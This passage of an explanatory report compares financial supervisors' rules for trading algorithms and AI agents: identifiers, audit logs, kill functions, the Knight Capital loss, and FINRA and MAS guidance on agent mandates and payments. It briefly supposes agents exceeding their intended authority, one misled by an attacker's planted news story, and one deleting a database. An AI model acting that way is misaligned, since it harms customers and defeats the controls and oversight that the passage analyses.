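Like the general rules, the financial rules accept long-lived credentials. Under PCI DSS, a system password can last 90 days if the bank's risk analysis supports that interval. DORA's rules may add some work for a bank that uses short-lived certificates, because they require an up-to-date register of certificates for systems that support critical or important functions. If certificates last only an hour, the bank would need software to maintain the register.

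The largest omission in these rules is delegation. The maintenance agent's tokens could show that a sub-agent restarted a server for Dana. But a bank could pass an inspection with logs that name only "refund-agent", even if three other agents had handled the complaint first and nobody could tell which of them had misread it.

The bank can usually follow both the joint guidance and the financial rules. It can give the agent an hourly certificate, check each refund against the disputed payment, log the full chain of agents and keep the entries for five years. The financial rules set minimums for most of this, and a supervisor is unlikely to object to better evidence. The exception is the content of customers' messages, because the joint guidance favours recording prompts, while the financial rules require the bank to remove or protect much of what those prompts contain.

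## How financial supervisors treat trading algorithms and AI agents

Financial supervisors have regulated trading algorithms, one kind of autonomous software, for years. A trading algorithm determines whether and when to place an order, at what price and for how many shares, and it may do this thousands of times before a person checks its activity. EU law calls this algorithmic trading whenever software sets such details with little or no human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so it covers both a simple formula and a language model that sets the price of an order.

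### Two algorithms behind one order

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets organisational rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine which instrument to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which determine how to trade it. An order execution algorithm might split 50,000 shares into small orders on several exchanges so that the price moves less.

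Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, a firm that reports a transaction must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for the execution of the trade. The detailed 2017 standard requires a separate identifier for each set of program code or trading strategy. The firm must use that identifier consistently and never reassign it to another algorithm. Trading venues keep similar details of every order, including those that never lead to a trade, for at least five years.

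Suppose the Frankfurt bank with the refund agent also trades shares on its own account. A simplified order record might look like this:

```
time                 2026-12-03T10:15:42.318207Z
event                new order
order                A-774120
submitted by         the Frankfurt bank
client               none (own account)
investment decision  algorithm INV-0417
execution            algorithm EXE-2088
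instruction          buy 5,000 shares in Company X at up to 31.40 euros
```

If the bank sends 400 of these orders in two seconds and the share price jumps, an investigator can sort them by algorithm. The bank's records should show how many purchases INV-0417 requested. If it requested one and EXE-2088 sent 400 orders, the fault is probably in execution. The venue also has every other participant's orders, so the investigator can check whether the bank caused the jump or reacted to it. The order record doesn't contain the prices or news that INV-0417 received, so the investigator has to get those from the bank.

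Each field holds only one name, so when several algorithms contribute to a decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. A delegation token with nested actors would record the others too. If a client chose the shares, the investment decision field stays empty, so the record omits any algorithm the client used.

### How closely the clocks must agree

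An investigator who combines records from several firms needs to know which order came first. The EU's 2017 clock standard allowed high-frequency traders' clocks to differ from universal time by at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). The limit was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by telephone.

If one high-frequency firm's clock is 100 microseconds fast and another's is 100 microseconds slow, both firms comply, but their clocks differ by 200 microseconds. If two orders, one from each firm, are less than 200 microseconds apart, an investigator can't tell from the firms' timestamps alone which came first.

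Regulation Tomorrow reports that a new regulation repeals the 2017 standard on clock synchronisation. The regulation is one of several market data standards that came into force on 23 November 2025, with some provisions applying from 2 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Authorisation, organisational and transparency standards applicable to consolidated tape providers* (2025). The underlying law used to require only trading venues and their members to synchronise their clocks, but it now also covers others, such as firms that publish trading data.

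Most agents don't need clocks this precise. A language model takes seconds to choose an action, so millisecond precision is enough to order one agent's steps, and trace identifiers already show which step caused which. The rule is useful because it sets a specific tolerance, whereas SP 800-53 leaves the tolerance to each organisation. Under SP 800-53, two companies investigating a shared incident may find that they chose very different ones.

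### Testing before release and stopping afterwards

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, the regulation requires it to test the algorithm away from its live systems and get authorisation from a person designated by senior management. The tests must cover both normal and stressed markets. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months. It must launch the algorithm within preset limits, such as caps on the number of instruments and the value of orders.

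The firm must also block any order with an extreme price or excessive size. Somebody must monitor all trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event.

If all this fails, the firm needs what the European Commission calls "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, clarified in 2017 that the firm doesn't have to build a single button that cancels everything for every type of asset, but it must be able to cancel the orders immediately by some means.

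The same article requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, the bank would have to cancel everyone's orders to stop EXE-2088, and the people in charge might hesitate for several minutes while the bank lost money.

A kill function can't undo trades that have already gone through. The equivalent for the maintenance agent would be to cancel any queued restarts and revoke its credentials, which would not restore a database it had already deleted.

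### The US market access rule and Knight Capital

The US approach puts the main duty on the broker whose connection carries an order to the exchange. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the 2010 market access rule, requires a broker with market access to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear mistaken or duplicated. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, even if the customer has sophisticated controls of its own. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

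Knight Capital, a large US broker, shows why the controls belong outside the algorithm. In July 2012 a technician copied new trading software to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and the eighth server still had the code for that function. When trading opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without detecting that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

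Every order came from a genuine Knight system with valid access to the market, so checking identity would not have helped. A record of the software version on each server would have helped by showing that one was different. Knight's staff made the loss worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

Knight's systems had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. FINRA's 2026 oversight report still covers the rule.

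### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Some agents fall directly under the trading rules. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists "trade execution agents" among the kinds that brokerages are starting to explore. These agents analyse market conditions, generate strategies and carry out transactions with varying amounts of human oversight. An EU firm that used one would have to give it an algorithm code, test it and be able to cancel its orders.

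The trading rules are only a model for other agents, and three features of algorithmic trading make the rules easier to apply there than elsewhere.

| | Trading algorithm | General agent, such as the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Place, change or cancel an order | Anything its tools and permissions allow |
| Version | Code that the firm releases and approves | Model, instructions, tools and memory, which may change separately |
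| Central record | Trading venue keeps every participant's orders | Each company keeps its own logs |

The most important difference is that trading algorithms can take only a limited set of actions. A broker can describe a dangerous order with a few numbers, so a program can block it within microseconds. Nobody can write an equally short rule for a dangerous shell command. But this comparison makes trading algorithms look slightly easier to control than they are, since Knight Capital's did enormous damage using only valid orders.

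Versions are harder to define for agents. If the Frankfurt bank replaced INV-0417 with an agent that reads the news, it would have to decide whether a new prompt creates a new algorithm. Treating it as a new algorithm makes sense if the prompt changes the trading strategy, since the code must be unique for each strategy. An agent's memory is harder to version, because it can change how the agent trades without anyone releasing a new version. The bank could approve each change to the memory as an update, or clear the memory every night.

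No public body or exchange receives records of what maintenance agents do, so a victim has to rely on the operator's records, as Services Australia did. Collecting every agent's logs centrally seems unrealistic because they contain so much private material. It is more plausible where agents already pass through a shared system, such as a card network or a cloud provider.

Several parts of the trading rules carry over well:

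- A permanent code for each approved version, which the operator never reuses
- A named person who authorises each substantial change
- Limits enforced by a program that the agent can't alter
- A tested way to stop one agent, with a list of its pending actions
- Low limits at first, which the operator raises as evidence accumulates

Stress tests carry over less well to AI agents, because doubling the number of messages tests whether a system can cope with load, but an agent may fail because of one sentence. If the bank's new agent read a false takeover story planted by an attacker, the order limits would cap its first purchase, but it might still spend its whole permitted amount on shares the attacker wanted to sell.

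### What FINRA has told brokerages

Supervisors have mostly responded to AI agents by advising firms on how to meet existing duties. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, emphasises that FINRA's rules are intended to be technology neutral. A brokerage must have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, whether an employee or an agent does the work.

FINRA warns that an agent may act without human approval or exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Actual and intended authority differ if, for example, a manager wants an agent to rebalance only one client's portfolio but gives it access to all of them. A permission check would not stop the agent from rebalancing a second portfolio, because that is within its actual authority, though outside its intended authority.

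The chapter also warns that complicated reasoning over many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, where to involve a human, and how to restrict what agents do. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version a firm used and when. None of the four sets of financial rules on system accounts and audit records expressly requires a log of the model version.

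However, Ruppert's post, which Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026, ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. A brokerage therefore doesn't break a rule merely by ignoring FINRA's suggestion to keep prompt logs. But if an agent misbehaves and the brokerage can't explain why, FINRA could argue that the firm's supervisory system was not reasonably designed.

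FINRA's report for 2027 also examines AI agents. The regulator wants brokerages to tighten their controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 7 December 2026).

### Singapore's final guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft from November 2025. The guidelines cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

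Expectations for financial institutions on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027. Those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, which are more relevant to an agent's daily operation, follow a year later. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

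The guidelines make the board and senior management responsible for effective oversight, with clear accountabilities. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution also remains accountable for AI that somebody else developed or operates, if it uses that AI to deliver its services. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not in itself an offence, but MAS can consider compliance when it assesses a firm's risk. That gives them more force than the joint guidance, whose authors don't supervise its readers.

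In July 2026, MAS published a separate white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), with banks and financial technology firms. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), SAFR proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's action before the agent carries it out, to keep it within a set mandate and risk limits. This is similar to the market access rule, but for payments or investment advice instead of orders. Firms have tested SAFR in areas including payments, treasury operations, wealth management and compliance reviews.

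| | FINRA | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's authority | Warns that agents may exceed it | Wants institutions to establish it before a customer's agent transacts |
| Human oversight | Suggests considering where to involve a person | Wants stronger controls as an agent's discretion and impact grow |
| Traceability | Suggests tracking actions, prompts, outputs and model versions | Proposes recording each action before it happens |
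| Senior managers | Relies on general supervision rules | Expects clear accountability from the board and senior management |
| Force | No new requirements | Supervisory guidelines from October 2027; SAFR is a proposal |

### Which manager answers

A registry entry naming Lena as the refund agent's owner helps the bank's staff, but a supervisor usually wants a more senior person named as well. The UK has the most developed system for this, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

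The UK also regulates more junior staff who approve trading algorithms or monitor whether the algorithms comply with the rules. Their firm must certify every year that they are fit for the job. In 2018 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, told banks to keep an inventory of their algorithms, which is much like a registry of AI agents with owners and approval dates.

It is hard to judge whether a manager took "reasonable steps" when nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. A manager who approved an agent after reading the agencies' warning about unpredictable agents would presumably need to show that it had limits, had been tested and could be stopped. Logs could protect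 the manager, since they may contain the only evidence that the limits were in place when the harm occurred.

Other supervisors take a similar position. ESMA stated in 2024 that a firm's management body is responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. That year, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission made senior management responsible for overseeing language models. It classed investment advice from these models as high-risk and expects a person to review the output before it reaches a client. That review works for advice, but a trading agent may act before anyone reads its output.

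In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance calling for models to be validated by people who had not developed them and had no stake in whether they were valid. The guidance was written for quantitative models, such as those that estimate losses on loans, and validating a credit model's forecasts is very different from validating an agent that can also move money. Since 2017, FINRA has required the people mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders. No comparable registration exists for the people who write an agent's instructions.

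### Agents that start payments

A bank has more trouble identifying a customer's agent than its own. It controls the refund agent and issued its certificate, but it knows nothing about software that a customer installed at home. At the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) attributes this advice to a lack of safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and within their users' instructions. Chia added that a financial institution doesn't know whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is staying within its mandate.

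If the agent logs in as the customer, the bank's log shows only the customer. Under EU payment law, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, a record that somebody used their card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that they authorised it. Even a complete and accurate log could therefore leave the bank without evidence of what the customer wanted.

MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to supply that evidence. The name echoes "know your customer", the checks banks make before opening an account. Suppose a customer, Mei, asks an agent to buy a printer for up to S$300 by Friday.

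| What the protocol would tell the bank | Mei's agent |
|---|---|
| Who the agent is | A shopping agent from a named developer |
| Whom it represents | Mei |
| What authority it has | It may pay from one account |
| Its mandate | One printer, at most S$300, by Friday |
| Its origins and reliability | Its developer, and evidence of how well it has performed |

The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent its own secure channel. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) describes the protocol as a proposal that MAS will help develop, so banks can't use it yet. Reliability will probably be the hardest item to establish. A developer can sign a statement about who made an agent, but a good record with printers is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a malicious web page.

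MAS will also set up a sandbox (a supervised trial) for agents that use digital money such as tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. In one trial, an agent could monitor a company's cash balances and upcoming payments, then decide when to move funds. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. This separation is wise because an attacker who persuades the company to widen the mandate would still face the bank's limits.

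Payment companies are working on ways to prove that a customer authorised a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If not, they sign their conditions in advance, and the agent must find a purchase that meets them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, uses HTTP Message Signatures so that a shop can check that Visa has approved the agent. The two protocols solve different problems, since an approved agent may still buy something the customer never asked for.

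A signature on the exact basket is better evidence than a signature on conditions, because it fixes the shop and the amount, and the bank can compare both with the payment. Signed conditions leave the choice to the agent, so a S$299 printer from a dishonest shop would satisfy Mei's mandate.

EU law makes the second arrangement difficult. When a customer has to authenticate an online payment, the authentication must be specific to the amount and the payee. A customer who signs "one printer, up to €300" has not agreed to an exact amount or a particular shop. Unless an exemption applies, such as the one for small payments, the agent has to come back for approval once it has found a printer with a definite price and seller.
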